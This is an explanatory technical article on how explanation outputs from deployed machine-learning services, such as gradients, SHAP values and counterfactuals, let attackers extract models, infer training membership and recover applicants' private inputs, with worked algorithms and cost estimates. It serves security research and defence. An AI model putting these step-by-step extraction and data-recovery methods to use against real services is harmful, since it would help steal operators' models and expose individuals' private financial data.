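# How attackers use model explanations to copy, probe and mislead deployed machine-learning systems

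## What an explanation service returns and who can misuse it

A deployed machine-learning model takes an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and returns a prediction. Most of these models are too complicated for anyone to work out the reason for a prediction from their parameters, so researchers have built methods that produce a reason afterwards. An explanation is an output that a service returns with a prediction to show why the model made it. It may be a short list of the features that counted most towards a refusal, a heat map over an image, or a slightly different application that the model would have accepted. Developers use explanations to find faults in a model, and applicants use them to learn what they could change. The law sometimes requires lenders or other decision-makers to give reasons.

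The same output is useful to people with other aims. In model extraction, a user can build a copy of the model by sending many chosen inputs and keeping the explanations. In membership inference, a user tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. A user may also recover an input that another customer submitted, or find inputs that the model gets wrong. Probing means sending queries to learn about the model rather than to use its answers. It is a concern for the operator, who runs the model and answers the queries. How much an explanation helps the prober depends on the kind of explanation, what the prober already has, and how much the predictions alone would reveal.

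### One request

Take a model f that an operator trained on a dataset D. A caller sends an input x. A conventional service answers with a prediction o(x), which may be a bare label ("refused") or a score for each class. If the service has an explanation endpoint, the caller also receives an explanation e(x). Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, write it as

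e(x) = φ(f_D, x; R)

where φ is the explanation method and R stands for whatever else the method consumes, for instance a set of reference records or a program that generates alternative inputs. R deserves attention because it can be private too. If the method compares an applicant with a sample of the operator's past customers, the answer depends on those customers.

*Prediction Explanations for deployment (Serverless)*, a documentation page from DataRobot, which hosts predictive models for businesses, shows a sample response in which a model assigns a record a probability of 0.3112. The response also lists a base value of 0.3964 and contributions of +0.0535 from the number of diagnoses, −0.0490 from a feature named "number_inpatient", and −0.0897 from all the remaining features together. These add up to the prediction: 0.3964 + 0.0535 − 0.0490 − 0.0897 = 0.3112. The response gives about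 ten digits of each number. A human reader needs perhaps two, but an attacker who wants to solve equations can use all of them.

### How the common methods work

Most explanations in the attack literature are saliency maps, also known as feature attributions: they give each input feature or pixel a score for its influence on the prediction. The simplest is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature:

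gᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations* (Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) covers two implementation details that matter to an attacker. The first is whether the service differentiates the model's raw class score (the logit) or the probability computed from the scores of all the classes. The second is whether it returns the gradient with its signs or only the absolute values, which make a cleaner picture but hide whether raising a pixel's value raises or lowers the score. The caller can usually tell whether the signs are included by looking for negative numbers.

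A gradient describes the model at one point only, and it can be close to zero where the model is already certain. Integrated Gradients averages it along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the real one:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice the software replaces the integral with a sum over a fixed number of steps. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

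SmoothGrad deals with a different nuisance, the speckle in raw gradient images. It adds random noise ε to the input n times and averages the gradients:

SG(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ g(x + εₖ)

Grad-CAM works on image networks built from convolutional layers. Such a layer produces a stack of small grids Aᵏ, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight aₖ, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image:

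CAM(x) = max(0, Σₖ aₖAᵏ)

The caller gets a blurred patch over the region that counted, with far less detail than a gradient has.

These four methods need the network's derivatives. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) gets by with predictions. As Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, describe the procedure, the software generates altered versions z of the input, obtains the model's prediction for each, weights them by their closeness to x, and fits a simple model, commonly a linear one with few nonzero coefficients. In symbols, and leaving out the penalty that keeps the coefficients few, it chooses coefficients e and a constant b to minimize

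Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − e·z − b)²

where π(z) is the closeness weight. The coefficients are the explanation. IBM's *Explaining model transactions* puts the number of nearby points that its version analyzes at up to 5,000.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Put the features in some order and reveal them to the model one at a time, filling the gaps with values from a set of background records. Each feature gets the change in the model's average output at the moment it appears, and its SHAP value is the mean of that change over all possible orders:

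φᵢ = average over orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of features already revealed, and v(S) is the average output when only those features hold their true values. The base value is the average output with no features revealed. Adding the SHAP values to it gives the prediction, as in the DataRobot specimen. The number of possible orders grows very quickly as features are added, so software uses only a sample of them. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* warns that attributions can change dramatically when the user raises the number of samples or switches the baseline.

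A counterfactual explanation has a different form. It is a nearby input that would have received a different decision:

x_cf = the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) gives another label

Search programs use different methods. Growing Spheres samples points in expanding shells around x until one gets a different label. The method of Wachter and colleagues uses optimization to balance closeness to x against reaching the desired output. NICE (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations) starts from a real record with a different prediction and swaps feature values between that record and x. Hamdache and colleagues point out that none of these methods guarantees the closest possible answer. But the answers they return are always across the decision boundary (the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes), and usually close to it.

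### A credit model worked by hand

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

s = 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.2

with income and debt in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone whose score is zero or more. An applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 20 and one missed payment scores 2.0 − 2.0 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, a refusal. The lender's average past customer scores 0.7, and the lender uses that average as the SHAP base value. For a linear model, a SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average.

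| Feature | Applicant | Average customer | Gradient | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 60 | 0.04 | 0.04 × (50 − 60) = −0.4 |
| Debt | 20 | 15 | −0.10 | −0.10 × (20 − 15) = −0.5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.4 |

As a check, 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.6. The gradient and SHAP rank the features differently. Missed payments have the largest gradient because one more missed payment lowers the score more than a one-unit change in any other feature. Debt has the largest SHAP value because it lowers this applicant's score the most relative to the average customer's. Integrated Gradients, with the average customer as baseline, gives the same numbers as SHAP here. SmoothGrad gives the same numbers as the gradient because the slope is the same everywhere, so noise doesn't change it. A counterfactual might be the same applicant with an income of 65 or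 a debt of 14, either of which brings the score to zero.

A competitor who sends this request and receives the gradient can recover the whole model from one answer. The gradient is the list of weights, and subtracting the weighted features from the score leaves the constant: −0.6 − (2.0 − 2.0 − 0.8) = 0.2. With SHAP values, the competitor needs two requests. If the second is for an applicant with an income of 51, a debt of 21 and two missed payments, the SHAP values are −0.36, −0.6 and −1.2. They differ from the first set by 0.04, −0.10 and −0.8, which are the weights, because each feature is one higher than before. Dividing each SHAP value by its weight then gives the applicant's distance from the average customer, and subtracting that from the applicant's own value gives the average. The competitor could not learn these averages from scores alone, however many it collected.

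Returning a probability instead of a score hardly changes what a caller can learn. If the lender converts the score with the usual logistic function, the applicant's probability of approval is 0.35, and each gradient is multiplied by 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. A caller who sees the probability can calculate this factor and divide it out. Real models are seldom linear, which protects them because the gradient at one input describes the model only near that input.

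### Which services return explanations

Amazon and Google have both sold explanations as part of model hosting. AWS's *Invoke the endpoint* says that a caller of Amazon's SageMaker Clarify can turn on explanations with a parameter in the request. The response then includes both the prediction and a list of attributions from Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only predictions. Google Cloud's *Method* page documents an explain call that also returns predictions and explanations together. The caller can't change the attribution method, but can choose the baseline and increase the number of paths or steps to reduce the approximation error. These settings are useful to analysts, but also to attackers. In the credit example, a caller who sets the baseline knows each feature's distance from it and can calculate the weights from a single answer. For explanations by example, the caller can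 choose how many neighboring examples to receive, or request embeddings, which are the model's internal coordinates.

Both products are being phased out. Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on March 16, 2026 and will shut down its interfaces a year later. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026, but existing customers can keep using it, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. Neither company gives security as a reason. Both direct customers to the open-source SHAP library, and Google also directs them to LIME. Operators who still want explanations will therefore compute them with much the same software on their own servers, and could still return the same numbers to callers.

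DataRobot returns explanations on request from the same endpoint as predictions, and for SHAP the caller can ask for every feature at once. Its default method, XEMP, returns the exact strength along with a coarse indicator that runs from "+++" to "---". BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, has a function that extends the ordinary prediction function to include explanations, according to Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview*. SAP offers a model for business tables, SAP-RPT-1.6, that predicts from example rows. On request, it returns importance scores for up to 20 columns and the positions of up to 20 example rows that mattered most, both taken from the model's internal attention weights. MaxMind, which scores online transactions for fraud, returns reasons for each score and a risk multiplier to callers of its minFraud Factors service.

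Hamdache and colleagues also name Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning and IBM's Watson OpenScale as platforms of this kind, but the documentation for these two fits that description less well. IBM describes explanations that a user opens in a console for one past transaction at a time, and Microsoft presents its interpretability tools as part of a dashboard for debugging models.

Strangers may not be able to collect raw attributions at will. A DataRobot request needs an access token, and in a typical deployment the operator's own application holds the token and controls how much of the answer an applicant sees. A lender, for example, may turn ten-digit SHAP values into a sentence about high debt. MaxMind's case is closer to the setting assumed in attack papers, because the callers are outside businesses querying a model they don't own.

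### Describing an attacker

To judge whether an attack would work against a particular service, an operator has to know the assumptions behind the attack. Oksuz and colleagues propose recording six things: the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the model, what the service returns as a prediction, how the attacker obtains explanations, what other data and models the attacker has, and how many queries the attacker may send and whether each may depend on earlier answers (adaptivity). Their survey covers attacks on confidentiality, namely extraction, membership inference and the recovery of private inputs. The same six items can also describe evasion, where someone alters an input so that the model misclassifies it, and the planting of a backdoor, a pattern in the training data that later makes the model err on inputs carrying it.

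Two attacks that both go by the name "black-box" differ on nearly every line.

| | Hamdache and colleagues | Quan and colleagues, evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Decide whether a record was in the training data | Alter an input until the model misclassifies it |
| Knowledge of the model | Feature types and ranges, possible classes; no weights | No weights or gradients; one variant requires the name of the explanation method |
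| Prediction returned | Label only | Class probabilities in one setting, top label only in another |
| Explanation | LIME or a counterfactual, from the service | Saliency map, from the service |
| Other resources | About 30 to 100 records whose membership the attacker knows | One variant needs a model of the attacker's own to adjust |
| Queries | One per target after calibration | Many, each chosen in the light of earlier answers |

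A single assumption can decide whether an attack is realistic. The attack Hamdache and colleagues describe needs only one query per target, so it would get past the query limits and the filter for near-duplicate requests that they assume the operator has in place. But the attacker must first get some records that were certainly in the training data. The researchers suggest that the attacker could have contributed data to a jointly trained model, or that part of the training set could have leaked. Many attackers would have neither option.

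Query counts can also be ambiguous. When one request for a LIME explanation makes the server evaluate its model on 5,000 nearby points, the attacker sends one query and receives a summary of 5,000 results. Oksuz and colleagues therefore want studies to state whether they count external requests or internal model evaluations, and how many numbers each response contains. The internal evaluations take up the operator's computing time, and DataRobot warns that XEMP explanations can take 100 times as long as plain predictions.

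### What "black-box" leaves out

Security researchers have long divided attackers into white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters, and black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and look at outputs. The black-box category made sense when outputs were labels or scores, but now that outputs can include explanations, it covers services that have very little in common.

In the credit example, a caller who receives only "refused" learns that a certain weighted sum is below zero. No number of such answers reveals the overall scale of the weights, because doubling all the weights and the constant leaves every decision the same. If the service returns the score, each request gives the caller one equation, so four well-chosen requests are enough to find the three weights and the constant. If it returns the gradient as well, one request is enough. The parameters are secret in all three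 cases, so all three attackers are black-box attackers.

The advantage of receiving gradients rather than only scores grows with the size of the input. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. A caller who sees only scores can estimate the gradient by changing each value slightly in turn, which takes 3,073 requests, including one for the unaltered image. The gradient endpoint returns the whole gradient in one request. Calling this attacker white-box would also be wrong, because the attacker doesn't have the model's parameters. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the model and disclosure by the interface are separate matters and that a paper should report both. An operator learns very little from reading that an attack "works in the black-box setting" unless the paper also reports what the interface returned.

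### Five ways to obtain an explanation

The obvious way for an attacker to get an explanation is to request one from the operator's endpoint. Oksuz and colleagues call an explanation obtained this way target-released. Most of the attacks in the survey assume this route, and the operator has the most control over it, since the operator can restrict the endpoint, make its explanations less precise or shut it down.

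Closing the explanation service may not be enough, because an attacker can often derive explanations without the operator's help. LIME and the model-agnostic versions of SHAP need only predictions, so a caller can run them against the prediction endpoint. In the credit example, raising the applicant's income from 50 to 51 moves the score from −0.60 to −0.56, and the difference is the gradient for income. An attacker can also train a surrogate, a model that imitates the target, and compute explanations on that. Explanations derived in these ways take more queries or are less exact, but Oksuz and colleagues cite attacks that keep part of the advantage of explanations against models that offer none.

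The third route is secondary disclosure, in which a service produces an explanation for a legitimate customer and an attacker later obtains it through a breach, an interception or a social media post. Suppose an attacker who has already worked out the lender's weights and averages sees a refused applicant's SHAP values of −0.4, −0.5 and −0.4 for income, debt and missed payments. The attacker can calculate the applicant's income as 60 − 0.4/0.04 = 50, debt as 15 + 0.5/0.10 = 20, and missed payments as 0.5 + 0.4/0.8 = 1, even though the explanation didn't list these figures. Limits on the number of queries don't prevent this, because the applicant's data leaks from a stored report.

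Attackers with privileged access, such as employees, contractors or auditors, may see quantities that exist only during training or debugging. One example is influence scores, which measure how much each training record contributed to a prediction. Oksuz and colleagues treat attacks that rely on such access separately because no outside caller could mount them, however strong their reported results.

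The last route is a published global artifact. An operator may release a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that approximates the complicated one for all inputs. Anyone can download it and study it offline, so the operator has no queries to count and cannot take it back. Naretto and colleagues, whose work the survey reviews, found that such a simple model could reveal more about who was in the training data than the original model did.

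The routes also differ in who is involved. A threat model should name the caller, the person whose data the explanation concerns, and the attacker. When a competitor probes a credit model with invented applicants, the caller is the attacker and the data describe no real person. With the leaked report, the applicant made an ordinary request, and the attacker may never have queried that applicant's record.

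### Measuring what the explanation adds

Prediction services leak without any explanations, so the success of an attack that uses explanations does not show that the explanations are to blame. The quantity that does is marginal leakage, the attacker's gain from explanations over the same attack with predictions only. Oksuz and colleagues define it as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M measures the success of the attack A, o stands for the predictions, e for the explanations, K for what the attacker knows or owns beforehand, and Q for the query budget. Everything except e has to be the same in both terms. If M is an error measure, so that lower is better for the attacker, the sign flips.

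M depends on the attack. For extraction, M can be fidelity (the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the target agree) after a fixed number of queries, or the number of queries saved in reaching a fixed fidelity. For membership inference, a suitable M is the share of true members the attacker finds while wrongly flagging at most, say, 1% of non-members, because an average over all records can look harmless even when the attacker is nearly certain about a few people.

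The credit model shows why the definition should include the query budget. Let M be the number of the model's four parameters that the caller has determined. After one query, a caller who receives scores and gradients knows all four parameters, while a caller who receives only scores knows none, so Δ is 4. After four queries, both callers know the whole model, so Δ is 0. A strict query limit therefore makes the explanation look more dangerous relative to the prediction, even though the limit never helps either attacker.

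Many published comparisons do not isolate the effect of explanations. A new attack may combine explanations with a better training procedure or a better way of choosing queries, and then beat an older attack that had none of these. Liu and colleagues, whose membership attack Oksuz and colleagues discuss, tested their own method without explanations. The remaining procedure, which perturbs parts of the image and queries the model repeatedly, still improved substantially on the older attacks. Part of the reported gain therefore came from the procedure, and an operator could not have prevented that part by switching off the explanations.

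## Copying a model from its gradient saliency maps

In the credit example, one gradient and one score were enough to recover three weights and a constant. The same method works for linear models of any size. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a single-layer network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. The network multiplies 784 pixel values by 784 weights, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability with the logistic function. An attacker who sees the gradient can divide out the logistic factor, as in the credit example, and recover every weight from one query, while an attacker who sees only probabilities needs 784 queries.

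In a network with hidden layers, the gradient differs between inputs, so one query is no longer enough. But in the most common kind of network, the gradient changes only in jumps, and Milli and colleagues found that these jumps reveal the hidden weights.

### Why the gradient moves in jumps

Take a network with d inputs, one layer of h hidden units and a single output. Hidden unit i computes a weighted sum Aᵢ·x of the inputs. It outputs the sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU (rectified linear unit). The network then adds up the units' outputs with weights wᵢ:

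f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

Call a unit active when its sum is positive. An active unit contributes the fixed vector wᵢAᵢ to the gradient and an inactive unit contributes nothing, so

∇f(x) = the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the active units

The inputs for which Aᵢ·x = 0 form a flat boundary, and the h boundaries divide the input space into cells. Within a cell, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. When an input crosses a boundary, one unit switches on or off, and the gradient changes by wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ. An attacker who has a gradient from each side of the boundary can subtract one from the other to get that unit's weights, except for the sign.

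To find the boundaries, the attacker picks a random line and requests gradients at its two ends and its midpoint. If the gradients at the left end and the midpoint differ, there is a boundary between those points, and the attacker keeps the left half; otherwise, the attacker keeps the right half. The attacker repeats this until the interval is shorter than a small length ε, then records the difference between the gradients at its ends. The next search starts just to the right of that interval. The attacker stops after h searches, with one vector for each hidden unit.

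### A two-unit network solved by hand

Suppose the secret model is

f(x) = 2max(x₁, 0) − 3max(x₂, 0)

and the attacker searches along the line (−1, −2) + t(1, 1). At position t the input is (t − 1, t − 2), so the first unit switches on at t = 1 and the second at t = 2.

| Position | Active units | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| t below 1 | None | (0, 0) |
| t between 1 and 2 | First | (2, 0) |
| t above 2 | Both | (2, −3) |

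The attacker first compares the gradients at t = 0 and t = 3. They differ by (2, −3), which is the sum of two units' jumps and matches neither one, so the attacker has to keep narrowing the interval. The gradient at the midpoint, t = 1.5, is (2, 0). This differs from the gradient at t = 0, so the attacker keeps the interval from 0 to 1.5. At t = 0.75 the gradient is still (0, 0), so the attacker keeps the interval from 0.75 to 1.5. Further halving closes in on t = 1, where the gradient jumps by (2, 0). A second search, from just after t = 1 to t = 3, finds a jump of (0, −3) at t = 2.

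A jump of (2, 0) could come from a unit 2max(x₁, 0) switching on or from a unit 2max(−x₁, 0) switching off. To decide between such possibilities, the attacker writes down a model that contains both versions of each unit, with unknown coefficients:

f(x) = s₁max(2x₁, 0) + s₂max(−2x₁, 0) + s₃max(3x₂, 0) + s₄max(−3x₂, 0)

Four output values are enough to find the four coefficients. The attacker queries two points in the same cell, and then their negatives:

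- f(1, 1) = −1, so 2s₁ + 3s₃ = −1
- f(1, 2) = −4, so 2s₁ + 6s₃ = −4
- f(−1, −1) = 0, so 2s₂ + 3s₄ = 0
- f(−1, −2) = 0, so 2s₂ + 6s₄ = 0

The first two equations give s₁ = 1 and s₃ = −1, and the last two give s₂ = s₄ = 0. This recovers the secret model, max(2x₁, 0) − max(3x₂, 0). For a network with h hidden units, the same step takes 2h output values, from h points in one cell and their h negatives.

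### What the algorithm assumes and what it costs

Milli and colleagues prove that the algorithm works under three assumptions about the hidden units' weight vectors Aᵢ. The vectors have length one, no two lie along the same line, and they are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. They regard the first two assumptions as harmless, because anyone can rescale a unit or merge duplicates without changing what the network computes. The third is more restrictive because it rules out any network with more hidden units than inputs. The formula for f also has no constant terms inside the units, so every boundary must pass through the origin, which is seldom true of a network in use.

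Within these limits, the attacker recovers the function exactly with O(h log h) queries, for a fixed chance of failure. The logarithm comes from the binary search. The line must be long enough to cross all the boundaries, and ε must be small enough to separate the two closest ones. On a random line, a range of about h² and a resolution of about 1/h³ are enough, so the number of halvings grows only as log h. The bound does not depend on d, the number of inputs.

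This is close to the best any attacker could do. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 784 × 100 + 100 = 78,500 parameters. Each answer contains 784 slopes and one output value, 785 numbers in all, so nobody could determine the parameters with fewer than 100 queries. An attacker who receives only the output gets one number per query and needs on the order of dh queries, which here means tens of thousands. (Although Oksuz and colleagues call these label queries, in the proof each returns the numerical output, which reveals more than a class label.)

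The same algorithm runs on gradients the attacker estimates from output values. Milli and colleagues show that the attack then takes O(dh log h) queries, so in this setting the explanation reduces the number of queries by a factor of about d.

Ordinary input checks would give an operator some protection. A random line soon leaves the range of valid pixel values, and the sign step needs the negative of every input it uses. A service that accepts only photographs, with brightness in whole numbers from 0 to 255, would refuse many of these queries and prevent arbitrarily small steps.

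### Training a surrogate to match the gradients

The proof covers networks with one hidden layer. For deeper ones, Milli and colleagues gave up exact recovery and trained a surrogate. The attacker collects some inputs, requests a prediction and a gradient for each, and trains the surrogate f̂ to reproduce both by minimizing

‖∇f(x) − ∇f̂(x)‖² + λ × prediction loss

The first term is the squared distance between the target's gradient and the surrogate's. The prediction loss measures how far apart the two models' predictions are, and λ sets its weight. Training on the prediction loss alone is the ordinary extraction attack, so it is the natural baseline. A surrogate can give the right answer for an image and still respond wrongly when the image changes slightly. The gradient term penalizes errors in the response to changes in every pixel at once, so the surrogate learns more from each query.

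The targets were small image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Milli and colleagues set aside 10,000 images for the attacker's queries and another 10,000 to test the surrogate. In the main experiments, the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. A convolutional surrogate for MNIST reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. The same kind of network on CIFAR-10 took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without them.

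Further tests replaced the attacker's images with random noise, as if the attacker had no idea what the target's inputs looked like. Both attacks got worse, but the one without gradients almost stopped working:

| Target | Attacker's queries | With gradients | Predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | Digit images | 95% after 10 | 95% after 1,000 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Noise | 84% after 10 | 71% after 10,000 |
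| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Noise | 50% after 10 | 11% after 10,000 |

With ten classes, 11% is barely better than guessing.

Gradients helped less with bigger networks. When the target was VGG11 or ResNet-18, two deeper architectures, they reduced the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a factor of ten, not a hundred. The attacker's choice of architecture also mattered. The factor was still about ten when a VGG11 surrogate was trained to copy a ResNet-18 target, but gradients helped very little when a ResNet-18 surrogate was trained to copy VGG11. These experiments measure the surrogate's accuracy, not its fidelity to the target, and two equally accurate models can make different mistakes.

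Later attackers applied the same method to other explanations, since any explanation that the surrogate can also produce can serve as a training target. Oksuz and colleagues single out an experiment by Yan and colleagues as a clean comparison because its attacks with and without explanations shared one design. Adding explanations raised the surrogate's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The gains were larger on the harder CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at 9.25 and 7.45 points. On the easier datasets, predictions alone already produce a good copy, so explanations have little room to improve it.

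*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) extends matching to graph networks, which classify structures such as molecules. The surrogate learns to rank the parts of each graph by importance in the same order as the target. In one test on NCI109, a dataset of chemical compounds, this raised fidelity by 11.59 percentage points over extraction from predictions alone. Oksuz and colleagues note that the gain varied with the architecture and explanation method.

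### When matching explanations does not help

Quan and colleagues tested explanation matching on four datasets and found that it can fail. They favored the attacker by providing the target's architecture and a subset of its training data, though not necessarily the labels. They measured how far the surrogate's accuracy fell short of the target's after a given number of queries.

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who saw only predictions needed 10,000 queries to bring the surrogate within 25 percentage points of the target. Matching gradients reduced this by 84%, to about 1,600 queries. Quan and colleagues put the saving at $2,100, based on a price of about 25 cents per query. However, a surrogate that trails its target by 25 points is a poor copy, so the figure is better evidence that gradients lower the cost of starting a copy than that they lower the cost of completing one. Several kinds of explanation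 also helped on MNIST.

The results differed on the other two datasets. On Covid, an image dataset, the surrogate without explanations ended up about 40 points behind the target. Most explanations made no consistent difference, and matching plain gradients made the surrogate worse. On HAR, a set of time series for recognizing human activities, matching made hardly any difference. Grad-CAM was the exception on both datasets. With 2,000 queries, it reduced the gap on Covid from 42 points to 30, and it helped marginally on HAR.

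Quan and colleagues link these differences to the size of the explanation values. They averaged the squared values of each explanation over 1,000 samples. For plain gradients, the average was 0.74 on CIFAR-10 and 0.075 on MNIST, but only 0.0022 on Covid and 0.0000000007 on HAR. They attribute the small values to overfitting, because a model that has fitted its training data too closely is very certain about similar inputs, which makes its gradients small.

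The pattern holds only roughly. Grad-CAM's average on HAR was 0.21, higher than that of any explanation on MNIST, yet it helped much less on HAR. Small values may also have hurt the attack because the training loss adds the explanation term with a weight of at most one, so a term made of tiny numbers barely affects the surrogate. An attacker could fix this by multiplying both explanations by a large constant, as long as the service returns enough digits. Small gradients are therefore not a reliable protection.

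### Attackers who have no images

In most of these experiments the attacker had suitable inputs to send. Data-free extraction removes this requirement by training a second network, called a generator, to invent them. The generator G turns random numbers z into an input x = G(z). The surrogate learns to agree with the target on these inputs, while the generator learns to produce inputs on which the two disagree:

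min over f̂, max over G, of the average disagreement between f̂(G(z)) and f(G(z))

As the surrogate improves, the generator has to look for new weaknesses, which become the next lessons. The images need not look like anything.

To improve the generator, the attacker must know how the disagreement L changes when the generated image changes. The chain rule splits this into two parts:

∇L = (∂L/∂f̂) × ∇f̂(x) + (∂L/∂f) × ∇f(x)

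The attacker owns the surrogate and can calculate everything in the first part. The only unknown in the second part is ∇f(x), the target's gradient. Attackers who see only predictions have to estimate it by sending slightly altered copies of each image, which uses extra queries. Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021) pointed out in *MEGEX* that a service that provides gradient saliency maps returns this gradient directly. The generator then receives the same training signal as if the attacker had the target's parameters.

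According to Oksuz and colleagues, *MEGEX* reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries, while the prediction-only attack needed 20 million. After 20 million queries, *MEGEX* reached 91.61%. The prediction-only baseline was Miura's team's own run of an attack by Truong and colleagues, who had reported a higher accuracy, 88.1%, with 20 million queries. Against that figure, the advantage of *MEGEX* at 20 million queries falls from about 10.5 points to 3.5. Prediction-only attacks have also improved since then. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) addresses a weakness of earlier attacks, in which the surrogate's accuracy swings as the generated images change, and an attacker without real test images cannot tell which version to keep.

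Even the smaller budget of 2.5 million queries is hard to use against a commercial service. It amounts to 50 queries for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and would cost the attacker $625,000 at the 25 cents per query that Quan and colleagues assumed.

### Why processed gradients sometimes help less

Services rarely return raw gradients, because processed ones make clearer pictures. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between raw gradients and SmoothGrad. But a follow-up to *MEGEX* with the same short title (Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, 2022) found a large difference in the data-free attack.

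Miura and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.54% accuracy, using a budget of 20 million queries. Raw gradients produced an accurate surrogate early on. With SmoothGrad, the surrogate's final accuracy was about 60% when the service averaged gradients over 25 noisy copies of the input, and about 40% when it used 1 or 10. Integrated Gradients also gave about 40%. On Fashion-MNIST, SmoothGrad worked about as well as raw gradients, and only Integrated Gradients failed. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, every method worked, even one that sent images from an untrained generator, so success there doesn't show whether the explanations helped. They conclude that harder datasets require more exact gradients.

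The two sets of results are compatible because the attacks use the explanation differently. Gradient matching trains the surrogate to reproduce the explanation. An explanation averaged over nearby points still describes the model, so matching it improves the surrogate. The data-free attack uses the explanation in place of the derivative at one exact point. If the explanation is wrong at that point, the attack updates the generator in the wrong direction, and the surrogate trains on less useful images. An attacker could then do better by ignoring the explanation.

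SmoothGrad would also complicate the exact algorithm for two-layer networks. In the worked example, about half of the noisy copies of the point at t = 1 fall on each side of the boundary, so if the noise is small, the service would return a gradient near (1, 0) there. The gradient then changes gradually instead of jumping, and a binary search that looks for any change can stop partway through the transition. An attacker can still recover the full jump by comparing points further from the boundary on each side, provided that no other boundary is close.

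There is more reason to doubt the weak result for Integrated Gradients. With a black image as the baseline, each pixel's attribution is its brightness xᵢ times the average slope between black and the actual image. To get gᵢ(x), the slope at the image itself, the attacker requests explanations for x and for a slightly brighter copy, (1 + α)x. For small α, the two attributions differ by α × xᵢ × gᵢ(x), so the attacker should divide the difference by both α and xᵢ, but Miura and colleagues' formula divides only by α. For a linear model with a weight of 3 and an input of 2, it returns 6 instead of 3. They also set α to 10⁻⁸. If they used single-precision arithmetic, as is usual for neural networks, 1 + 10⁻⁸ would round to 1 and the two images would be identical.

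Miura and colleagues instead attribute the failure to deep networks having cells so small that even a tiny change of brightness crosses a boundary. They may well be right, but if their code followed the printed formula, the experiment underestimates what a careful attacker could recover. The calculation is also unnecessary on services that let the caller choose the baseline, because a single request with a baseline very close to x in every pixel yields the gradient at x.

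Processing the gradients can even help an attacker. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) describes an attack on services that return no explanations. The attacker estimates the gradients by dividing each image into patches of similar pixels, altering one patch at a time and recording how the prediction changes. This takes one query per patch instead of one per pixel, and looks less like the pixel-level noise that some defenses detect. The attacker then discards extreme values and rescales the rest, because raw gradients vary too much from image to image to be a good training target.

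### Recovering the weights from outputs alone

Since 2020, cryptographers have built on the idea of recovering weights from jumps in the gradient and used it to attack deeper networks that return no gradients. These attacks are the baseline for judging what saliency maps add to an attacker's abilities.

Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, study services that return the raw score of every class. The attacker picks a point on each side of a boundary and changes each input slightly to measure how every score responds. The slopes at each point form a table called a Jacobian, with one row per score and one column per input. If a single hidden unit switches between the two points, each row changes along the direction of that unit's weights, and the size of the change shows how strongly the unit feeds that score. Suppose the two-unit network above had a second output,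 max(x₁, 0) + 4max(x₂, 0). At t = 1, the slopes of the first output jump by (2, 0) and those of the second by (1, 0), so the unit feeds the first output twice as strongly as the second.

Earlier attacks used only one output. Abad and colleagues combine all of them, which averages out some of the rounding error without additional queries. The improvement was clearest in single precision. Rounding is a serious obstacle for this kind of attack because the attacker estimates the slope by subtracting two nearly equal outputs and dividing by a small step. If outputs near 1 carry errors of about 10⁻⁷ and the step is 10⁻³, the slope is off by about 10⁻⁴. A gradient that the service computes directly avoids this loss, so an attacker with access to the explanation gets better precision and needs fewer queries.

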